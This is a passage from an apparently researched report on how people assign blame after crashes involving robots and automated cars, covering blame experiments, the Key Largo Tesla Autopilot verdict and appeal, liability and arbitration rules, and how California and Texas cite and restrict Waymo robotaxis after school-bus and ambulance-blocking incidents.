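There is less evidence about robots, but one experiment has an advantage over all those about cars because the participants really lost something. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie then set them a game with a $20 prize, miscounted their score and refused them the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students assigned it some moral accountability. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

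The students had chatted with Robovie and many thought it had feelings, so they may have reacted as they would to an unfair referee. A family that has lived with a humanoid for months could react even more strongly. But losing $20 is a minor grievance, and a person with a broken foot may care more about who can pay.

Christopher Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to judge workplace accidents that involved a person and a robot. Participants blamed the robot more when it was described as autonomous. A company that advertises its robot as autonomous could therefore shift some blame away from its staff, even if a remote helper was steering. In the car experiments, by contrast, people blamed the car and the company that made it by similar amounts. They may have been using the car as shorthand for the company, in which case blaming the machine does less to help anyone avoid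 blame.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different parties. Awad and Levine compared a person and a machine in the same car, after both had failed. People seem to assume that the person was there to catch the machine's mistakes, so they partly excuse the machine's error and judge the person's more harshly. Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a self-driving taxi with a human-driven one, each judged alongside the same careless pedestrian. With no supervisor to blame, people judge the machine more harshly because they expect more of it. Zhai and colleagues compared robotaxi passengers with taxi passengers, so their participants could hold the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the taxi passenger and still put most of the responsibility on the company.

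These findings suggest that lawmakers and courts should not expect the same bias in every case. If a car on Ford's BlueCruise hits a pedestrian, people may blame the supervising driver too much and Ford too little. If a driverless Waymo hits one, people may blame the company more than they would blame a cab firm for the same crash.

A study's wording can also create a difference in blame that has little to do with whether the driver is a machine. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment by Peng Liu and Yong Du in which participants blamed automation more than a human driver. The story attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness", which are different kinds of failure. A reader might forgive a brief lapse but expect a company to fix a malfunction before selling the car.

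The participants also don't represent everyone. The Robovie experiment used only students, and most of the car experiments used people who take online surveys for small payments. In the first of the British experiments, 73 per cent of the participants were women and the average age was 31. The judges are the exception, since they decide such cases for a living, but they had a page of facts instead of a trial with witnesses and expert evidence.

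Nearly all the experiments on cars also relied on written stories that participants knew were invented. Awad and Levine argue, plausibly, that this matters less when people judge strangers than when they predict their own behaviour. But their stories had no footage of a driver looking at her lap, no police chief and no headlines, and they concede that emotional details and other people's opinions would influence reactions to a real crash. Written stories may therefore understate how quickly people can come to blame one visible person.

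### What misplaced blame does to trust

Misplaced blame may at first protect trust in the machine. If the public believes that Vasquez killed Herzberg by looking at her phone, it has no reason to worry about Uber's software. The denials in the hospital simulation similarly kept people relying on a robot that failed too often. But trust based on the wrong explanation will suffer if the same software fails again with an attentive driver, or if investigators reveal that the company had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking.

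For the pedestrian, blaming the wrong person leaves much the same problem as blaming nobody. If the safety driver is convicted, she still doesn't know whether the next car will recognise someone pushing a bicycle, and the company isn't obliged to change the software. She may also be less likely to notice the problem than if nobody had answered for the crash, because the case looks closed. Elish adds that people who think an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. The injured visitor, for example, might never ask for the robot's records if the family persuades her that she stood too close.

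Misplaced blame also affects the people who work with machines or use them. A remote helper who expects to be blamed for software errors has a reason to refuse the job or hide mistakes. Passengers may hesitate to ride if others will hold them responsible for a crash they could not prevent. Buyers disliked it when drivers bore more liability than seemed fair.

Blame can also spread unfairly from one company to others. Zhang and colleagues found that trust in a computer driver after an accident correlated strongly (about 0.6) with participants' earlier attitudes to automated cars. The correlation was much weaker for human drivers, which suggests that participants judged them as individuals. People may see automated cars as all alike. If so, a crash caused by a careless company could damage trust in a careful one, and the careful company would gain less from its own record. This evidence is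 tentative because Zhang and colleagues measured earlier attitudes with only two questions.

Blame and trust are connected, but neither determines the other. In the same experiment, people who blamed the computer more trusted it less, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.49. Squared, these correlations mean that blame statistically accounts for roughly 10 to 24 per cent of the variation in trust. Even in the bus situation, where participants blamed the human driver more than the computer, they did not trust the computer more.

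None of these experiments compares blaming the wrong party with blaming nobody, so the claim that both damage trust equally is supported only by argument. Researchers could test it by telling participants that a court punished the safety driver, held the company responsible or found nobody at fault, and then telling half of them that the software had caused the crash. If the argument is right, participants told that the driver was punished should have the most trust at first and lose the most when they learn the cause.

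## Suing for damages after a crash in the United States

In an American injury lawsuit, each party's share of the fault usually determines how much it pays. The pedestrian with the broken leg has to choose whom to sue, get the evidence, and show that the defendant was careless or sold a defective machine. How hard this is depends on the kind of car that hit her.

If the car had driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, a person it hit can sue the driver for negligence. She needs to show only that a careful driver would have seen her and braked, and a witness or the driver's phone records may be enough for that. She can also sue the carmaker, which has far more money, but she must prove that the system was defective and that the defect helped cause the crash.

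A privately owned car might crash while driving itself, with its owner reading in the back seat. Nobody can buy such a car yet, so lawyers can only reason from existing law. The owner would not be driving, but the injured person could sue the owner for skipping a repair or sending the car out in weather that the manual ruled out. Florida also holds owners liable for the careless driving of people who borrow their cars, but it is unclear whether software counts as such a person. Otherwise, the injured person would have to bring a defect claim against the carmaker or the developer of the driving software.

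Someone hit by a robotaxi can sue the firm that runs it. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, Ryan Cowan (2026), a Californian lawyer who represents injured people, recommends claiming negligence as well as a defect. A negligence claim can focus on what the company's staff did, such as running cars in unsafe conditions, supervising remote assistants badly or ignoring earlier incidents. It can succeed even if the software worked as designed, and Cowan considers defects harder to prove.

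| | Driver assistance | Private car driving itself | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest party to sue | The driver | The carmaker or software developer | The robotaxi firm |
| Others she might sue | The carmaker | The owner, if careless | The software developer or the carmaker |
| What she must prove | The driver was careless | The system was defective | The firm was careless, or the system was defective |
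| Who holds the evidence | The driver, the police and the carmaker | The owner has the car, and the carmaker may have its data | The robotaxi firm |

### Florida's answer to who is driving

Under Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation and compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2025), a self-driving car's automated driving system is its operator whenever the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. The earlier rule, in Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), made the person who switched the system on the operator. An owner who switches the system on is therefore no longer the operator, but no company has become the operator instead.

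The rule applies only "for purposes of this chapter", which covers traffic law. It helps to decide who must obey a red light, but it does not settle who pays for a broken leg. A driving system has no money or insurance, and nobody can sue it. If several companies built and run the car, the rule does not settle which one is responsible. A judge might treat the software like an employee of the taxi firm, and the firm would then pay for the software's mistakes. Or the judge might treat it as a part of the car, like the brakes, and the pedestrian would have to claim against the maker.

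Florida's courts have yet to choose. In June 2026 the attorney Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, knew of no reported decision in the state on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles. According to a Florida Senate summary, the state's legislation exempts these vehicles from certain duties after an accident, including the duty to give information, so the pedestrian may have to find out from the police which company to pursue.

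### The crash in Key Largo

A claim over driver assistance has reached a verdict in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Autopilot's cruise control keeps to 45 miles an hour on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

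*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the facts both sides accepted before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them and never used its emergency brakes. The manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them turn it on on this road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had a record of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

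Other accepted facts helped Tesla. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet and that watching the road was his job. In the last five seconds he was better able than Tesla to prevent the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot.

Tesla usually blames the driver, and that defence had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash concerned a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom left the design and warning claims to the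 jury and, according to the defence law firm WSHB, dismissed the other two.

### Proving that a design is defective

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Jurors must also consider the state of the art when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. California has a similar pair of tests, but under its version of the risk-utility test, once a victim shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

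The plaintiffs against Tesla proposed three alternatives. Tesla could have used digital maps to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads (geofencing), watched the driver's eyes with a camera instead of only checking for hands on the wheel, or made the car brake for objects outside its lane. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that in 2019 only one car, a Cadillac, had geofencing, that only four monitored drivers by camera, and that no car on the market could have stopped in these conditions. Braking for everything beside the road would also make cars stop for imaginary obstacles, which could cause other crashes.

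Tesla's reply about braking is the most persuasive, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may get hit from behind. Its reply about geofencing is weaker. One Cadillac is enough to show that geofencing was feasible, even though it was part of a hands-free system, and Tesla's own manual said where drivers should not use Autosteer. Tesla also complains that nobody can tell which theory persuaded the jury. If so, its engineers cannot learn from the verdict which feature to change.

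The case is a poor guide to lawsuits over software that has learned its behaviour, because the plaintiffs did not have to show what was wrong inside a neural network. People decide whether to block the software's use on certain roads, and they can explain that decision. The failure to brake also resulted from such a decision. Tesla says that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes.

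The robotaxi that fails to recognise a woman on a crossing after dark is a harder case. Suppose her lawyer argues that the developer should have trained the network on more pedestrians in dark coats. To prove that this was a reasonable alternative design, an expert would have to:

1. obtain the network as it was on the night of the crash, along with the recordings from the car's sensors;
2. train a new version with the extra examples;
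3. run the recordings through the new version to see whether it recognises her in time;
4. test the new version on many other journeys to find out whether it makes new mistakes.

The company has the network, the training data and the computers, so the expert can do almost none of this without its cooperation or a court order. The last step may also produce a mixed result. If the new version prevented four injuries to pedestrians in every 100 million miles but caused three more rear-end injuries through needless braking, the jury would have to decide whether one fewer injury per 100 million miles makes the old version unreasonable. A company can also point out that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, which is relevant, but a design can be safer than a human driver and still lack an inexpensive improvement.

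The consumer expectations test seems easier to apply, since most jurors would expect a robotaxi to stop for someone in a crosswalk. But few jurors have ridden in one, and many of their expectations come from advertising. Some may expect it to drive as well as a careful person, while others may expect it never to make a mistake. California courts reserve this test for accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A plain failure to stop may qualify, but a dispute over whether the car should have swerved probably would not.

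Software updates also make the state-of-the-art rule hard to apply. If a company built a car in 2024 and changed its driving software a week before the crash, "the time of manufacture" could mean either date. The later date would usually help the victim, because engineers knew more by then.

A separate claim, for manufacturing defects, covers products that depart from their intended design. A badly calibrated sensor would qualify. An error in a trained network usually wouldn't, because every car in the fleet has the same copy and it is the network the developer meant to release. An injured pedestrian's lawyer could answer that the developer intended the car to stop for pedestrians. But if every unwanted result counted as a departure from the design, there would be no distinction between manufacturing defects and design defects.

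The lawyer must also say what the product is. The European Union's new liability rules expressly count software as a product, but American law has no single answer. Cowan suggests defining the product as the whole driving system, or as its software and sensors, and avoiding the words "ride" and "service", because a complaint about a service tends to turn into a negligence claim.

### Warnings about unknown faults

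To win a failure-to-warn claim in Florida, the victim must prove that the maker had a duty to warn, that its warnings were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the crash. The maker has no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows about.

Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone, and that clearer wording in the manual could not have helped McGee because he had never read it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025), Bloom found the manual's warnings apparently unambiguous but let the claim proceed, partly on the theory that they were hard to access. The manual was on the car's touchscreen, and on that theory McGee might not have read it because of how Tesla presented it. However, he admitted that he had not read the printed manuals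 for his other cars either.

The maker of a car that runs on learned software may not know what to warn about. Warning that the car sometimes makes mistakes doesn't tell anyone when to be careful. The maker could give a more useful warning, such as that the car detects dark clothing late on unlit streets, only if it had already found that weakness. It should probably then repair the software or keep the car off those streets instead. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, but a robotaxi passenger cannot brake and a pedestrian won't have seen a warning in the app.

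### Who holds the crash data

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of information, such as speed and braking, around a crash. Under federal law, that data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. A car with an automated system may record much more, including video and what the software recognised, and send it to the maker. Robotaxis also have logs from their remote assistants. A robotaxi's owner is often the company the victim is suing, and in those cases she cannot get the data from a cooperative owner.

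The parties to the Key Largo lawsuit argued for years over the car's data. Electrek (2025), a news site about electric cars, reports that the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, examined the car's computer and found that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had put sensor video and other data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said that it didn't exist. According to a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla explained that it had no access to the car's computers because it believed that the Florida Highway Patrol had them. In March 2024, almost five years after the crash, the parties were still arguing before a judge about missing video.

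Tesla eventually acknowledged having had the data. According to The Spokesman-Review, Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld it intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for related costs. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs' lawyers then told the jury a false story about a cover-up. Bloom ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages but let the lawyers mention it in their closing argument on liability. The plaintiffs needed an expert, a recovered computer and several years to obtain a file that Tesla had received within minutes, and a victim with a smaller claim would probably have given up.

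In October 2025 a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for withholding documents in another fatal crash case (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*). The company had repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle tests, then supplied them in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

Crash data can also clear the manufacturer, so a company with a good record has its own reasons to want reliable data. In one case, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

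Lawyers therefore advise acting quickly. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Mike Nelson tells Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until someone has worked out what happened, since insurers often write such cars off. For a robotaxi crash, Cowan recommends immediately sending the company a letter asking it to preserve sensor data, video, remote-assistance logs and investigation reports. He expects Waymo to object that much of this is a trade secret. A court can then issue a protective order, which lets the victim's side use the material but restricts whom they may show, so the next victim may have to seek the evidence from scratch.

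### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million.

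Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of this sum. Nobody had to prove that an engineer or manager committed a crime, so these damages offer a way to punish a company in cases where Danaher expects people to find no one who deserves punishment. But Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, so punitive damages should not be available when a well-tested network makes an error that is no one's fault.

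The remaining 67 per cent of the compensation, about $86 million, was McGee's share. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs cannot collect his from Tesla. He had settled with them separately, and few drivers have anything close to that much money. Victims may therefore not receive most of the compensation a jury thinks they deserve, even when it names everyone responsible.

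Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the award, according to Fortune (2025). After the trial, it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

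Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

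Several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, support Tesla, as do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. They want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla made the same argument to Bloom and added that the Constitution caps punitive damages at the amount of the compensation. The table shows what each outcome would cost Tesla if its share of the compensation stayed the same.

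| Possible outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
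| No liability | None | None | None |

The three-times limit matters only if it applies to Tesla's share, because three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. Tesla seeks to remove punitive damages altogether by relying on a Florida appeals court ruling that barred them in a case over another fatal crash from 2019. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the court held that the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or great injury.

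### Claims that never reach a jury

Trials like this are rare. Michigan Public (2025) reports that courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and that the company had settled others to avoid a trial. A victim can receive money years sooner from a settlement than from a verdict, but the parties often keep the terms secret and the company usually does not admit fault.

Smaller claims may not justify a lawsuit over a defect. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to $60,000 and experts would charge $150,000 to examine the driving software. A lawyer working for a third of the award would have to advance that $150,000 to earn $20,000. The pedestrian's best course is a simple negligence claim or a quick settlement, and neither is likely to establish why the car failed to detect her. A cyclist with a bent wheel can go to a small claims court, which in California hears individual claims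 of up to $12,500. That court is cheap and quick but not suited to examining a neural network.

Another obstacle for passengers is that they usually accept the company's terms when they install the app. Cowan checked Waymo's terms in March 2026 and found that account holders must take injury claims to arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker whom both sides help to choose. Under Waymo's October 2023 terms (Waymo, 2023), the arbitration is confidential and passengers cannot join their claims together. A passenger who starts a case pays at most $250 of the arbitration service's fees, and Waymo pays the rest. The same terms allow small claims to go to court and allow new users to opt out of arbitration by email within 30 days of first accepting the terms, though few are likely to do so before anything has gone wrong.

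The same terms limit Waymo's liability to the price of the ride, except for injuries caused by its negligence or by a defect in its services. Injured passengers can therefore still claim compensation, but without a jury or a public hearing. Motional, another robotaxi developer, also limits its liability to the fare, except for injuries caused by a design defect in its vehicle. A 2024 version of Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* required individual arbitration for injury and death claims.

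It is less clear whether these clauses bind a guest who rides on a friend's account. Waymo's terms include guests, but Cowan thinks it depends on facts such as whether the guest had a chance to read the terms, had ridden before or was a minor. A pedestrian without an account can go to court, but one with an account may first have to argue that the terms they accepted for taxi rides do not apply to a crash in which they were not a passenger.

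One crash can therefore lead to two proceedings. If the robotaxi that broke the pedestrian's leg also injured its passenger, a jury might find the software defective in the pedestrian's case while an arbitrator, hearing the passenger's case in private, finds no defect.

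## Fines, permits and recalls when there is no driver

When a robotaxi runs a red light at an empty junction, nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, so any response has to come from the police and the licensing authorities, whose usual methods depend on there being a driver.

An officer who sees a driver make an illegal turn stops the car and cites the driver, who pays a fine and may get points on their licence. In California, four points within twelve months can lead to a suspension. When an officer stops an empty robotaxi, there is no driver to cite and no licence to put points on. Parking tickets still work because the registered owner has to pay, whoever parked the car.

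Until July 2026, California police could ticket a driverless car for a parking violation but had no established way to cite it for a moving violation such as an illegal turn. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called this a "gap", according to the Miami Herald.

Moving violations caught on camera can also be charged to the car's owner instead of the driver. In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras, and when a car illegally passes a stopped bus, the registered owner gets the violation by mail. For a Waymo, the registered owner is Waymo LLC, as reported in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Each citation costs $300, according to an opinion column in School Transportation News.

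### California's notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a Californian officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The state uses "manufacturer" for the company that holds the permit, so the notice for a Waymo goes to Waymo and not to Jaguar, which built the car. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for cars in commercial service:

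1. The officer records that the automated system was engaged, which law the car allegedly broke, the date, time and place, and the licence plate.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the department within 72 hours.
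3. The company forwards the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has asked for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.
4. The department may demand more information, such as sensor data, the car's steering and braking commands, and video and audio of the stop.

The regulation sets no fine for a notice of noncompliance. Under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports critics' complaint that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass it on. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) addresses the failure to pass notices on, warning companies that they may lose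 their permit if they report late. The complaint about receiving notices still holds, because no set number of them leads to a penalty in the way that four points do for a human driver.

The procedure also relies on the company to report itself, because the regulation doesn't require the officer who makes a traffic stop to send the department a copy of the notice. The 72 hours start on receipt, and a notice left in an empty car may stay there until someone at the depot finds it.

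The department can use a notice to reduce the number of cars a company runs, confine them to a smaller area or certain types of road, shorten their hours, or require a person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company may ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime. The November ban that removed Waymo from California's freeways was a restriction of this kind. The department normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can skip this if there is an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information.

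### Texas sends the citation to the permit holder

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the automated driving system is the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, as in Florida. Unlike Florida's rule on who the operator is, the Texas rule also specifies who receives the citation. If the car runs under a state authorisation, which companies need to carry passengers or goods without a driver, the citation goes to the authorisation holder. Otherwise it goes to the owner. A robotaxi firm therefore receives the citation for an illegal turn whether the cause was the software, a dirty sensor or a remote assistant. The owner of a private self-driving car would receive it even if she was asleep in the back.

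The statute is less clear about Level 3 cars. Their automated systems also count as the operator, but the sentence about citations covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or Level 5. If a Level 3 car runs a red light while driving itself, a court may have to decide whether the person in the driver's seat, the owner or nobody should get the citation.

Texas is much slower than California to put a permit at risk over bad driving. Its motor vehicle department, TxDMV, can suspend or revoke an authorisation immediately if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date. But it can act on safety grounds only if a car is not in safe operational condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department must then give the company a reasonable period to correct the fault and certify the correction. If the company fails to do so, the department can suspend,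 revoke or restrict the authorisation, but the company can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorisation back. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* adds that the department is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet the serious-injury standard.

| | Human driver | Robotaxi in California | Robotaxi in Texas |
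|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the paper | The driver | The company with the permit | The company with the permit |
| Fine for the violation | Yes | None attached to the notice | Yes, through the citation |
| What puts the right to drive at risk | Points on the licence | Unreasonable risk, or a breach of the permit rules | Serious injury, actual or likely, or out-of-date paperwork |
| How soon the state can act | Once the points add up | Immediately, for an imminent hazard | After the company has had time to correct the fault, but immediately over paperwork |

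Companies in Texas had to comply with the new rules from 28 May 2026. Two incidents occurred in Austin earlier that year, before the rules applied, though some of the rules would have made little difference.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

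*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

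The assistant made an obvious mistake, but the system's design contributed too. The car had correctly stopped and requested help because its software was uncertain, yet one wrong answer was enough to send it past a bus with its lights flashing. The car's cameras were a few metres from those lights, while the assistant was more than a thousand miles away. A safer design might make the car wait whenever its own sensors still detect a likely stopped school bus, though more cars would then get stuck behind buses that are only parked.

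An officer in Austin could not have cited the assistant, because the assistant was neither in Texas nor driving. Waymo would receive any camera ticket as the registered owner, and under the new Texas rule it would also receive any citation from an officer. The safety board has named Waymo and the school district as parties to its investigation, but not the assistant. This outcome is better than the one in Tempe, where a single safety driver took nearly all the blame, and it puts the pressure on the company that trains the assistants and writes their prompts. Senators are now examining the assistants' work too, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

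### Robotaxis in the way of ambulances

On 1 March 2026 a gunman opened fire outside a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported three people killed by the gunman and 15 injured, while Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported three dead, including the gunman, and 14 injured.

City officials told two council committees on 29 April what the robotaxis did that night, The Austin Chronicle reported. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it to a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it.

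A second blockage drew less attention than the first, which was caught on video. Four or five Waymos stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, in a corridor firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances queued behind them. Firefighters and police signalled to the cars by hand for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. The companies are supposed to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the exclusion zone that night was much smaller.

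Officials said the blockage on Nueces Street did not affect patients' care. The effect of the Guadalupe Street blockage is less certain, because the Chronicle reported that reassurance only for Nueces Street. Police Lieutenant William White told the committees that officers had seen the cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023. A human driver who ignored an officer's signals for several minutes at a shooting could expect at least a citation.

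Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi* (2026) reported that Waymo had told the council it would not attend the April meeting. The company told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview". That may have told the officials everything they needed, but Austin residents got their explanation from the police, fire and ambulance services, which had not programmed the cars. Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, so the council could not threaten to withdraw a permit when Waymo stayed away.

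The new state law might not have helped much. An officer could now send Waymo a citation, but blocking an ambulance would not affect the company's authorisation unless it caused serious injury or was likely to. Texas requires companies to file a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with their cars, but California's rules are more demanding. Since July, companies there have had to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official's electronic request, tell their fleets to leave or avoid an area. A company that missed those deadlines at a shooting would have broken a condition of its permit, even if nobody was hurt as a result.

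### What recalls and federal investigations add

Two federal bodies examine driverless cars, and neither needs to find a driver to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends improvements, but cannot fine anyone or take a car off the road.

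A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it at no charge. For a driverless fleet, the fix is usually a software update that may be installed overnight in a depot, so the word "recall" is misleading. Because the cars share their software, one recall can cover nearly all of them. Waymo's June 2026 recall of nearly 3,900 cars probably covered almost its whole fleet.

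Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin allow a rough comparison of tickets and recalls. The school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, or one every four or five days. Waymo updated its software in November and announced a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, after NHTSA had opened an investigation. By 9 March the district had issued 25 tickets. If the two counts cover the same offences, only six more followed in 115 days, or one every 19 days. School holidays explain part of the fall, but the district had been issuing tickets since August, and the rate fell after Waymo changed the software.

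Waymos still passed stopped buses after the recall, on 12 and 14 January, and federal investigators are looking at another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A software update also doesn't address wrong answers from a human assistant unless it changes how much the car relies on them.

Federal scrutiny can also follow a fairly minor injury. In January a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came, according to a second account by the NTSB. Waymo reported the crash on 23 January and NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A human driver who caused minor injuries would be unlikely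 to attract two federal inquiries within weeks. California also requires robotaxi firms to keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision for three years. Such a rule might have shortened the argument over the missing data from Key Largo, although California's would not have covered a car with driver assistance.

California also connects recalls to permits. A company must send the department its defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA, and the department may immediately suspend the affected cars while the recall is open. This protects the public if the fault is dangerous. But a company that is unsure whether a fault amounts to a defect has a reason to decide that it doesn't, since reporting one could take its whole fleet off the road.

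### Does losing a permit do what a fine does?

The fine itself is too small to matter much to a company. Twenty-five tickets at $300 each come to $7,500. If an average ride costs $20, Waymo takes in that much from 375 rides, and it sells about 500,000 a week. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Tribune that Waymo paid every ticket on time while its cars continued to commit violations. He said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

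His comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. A commuter may meet a stopped school bus a few times a month, while a fleet of several hundred cars meets them all day and has far more chances to repeat the offence. Violations per bus encountered would be a better measure, but nobody has published that figure. Still, a ticket changes how a person drives because the driver pays it, whereas a company's accounts department can pay one without any engineer hearing of it.

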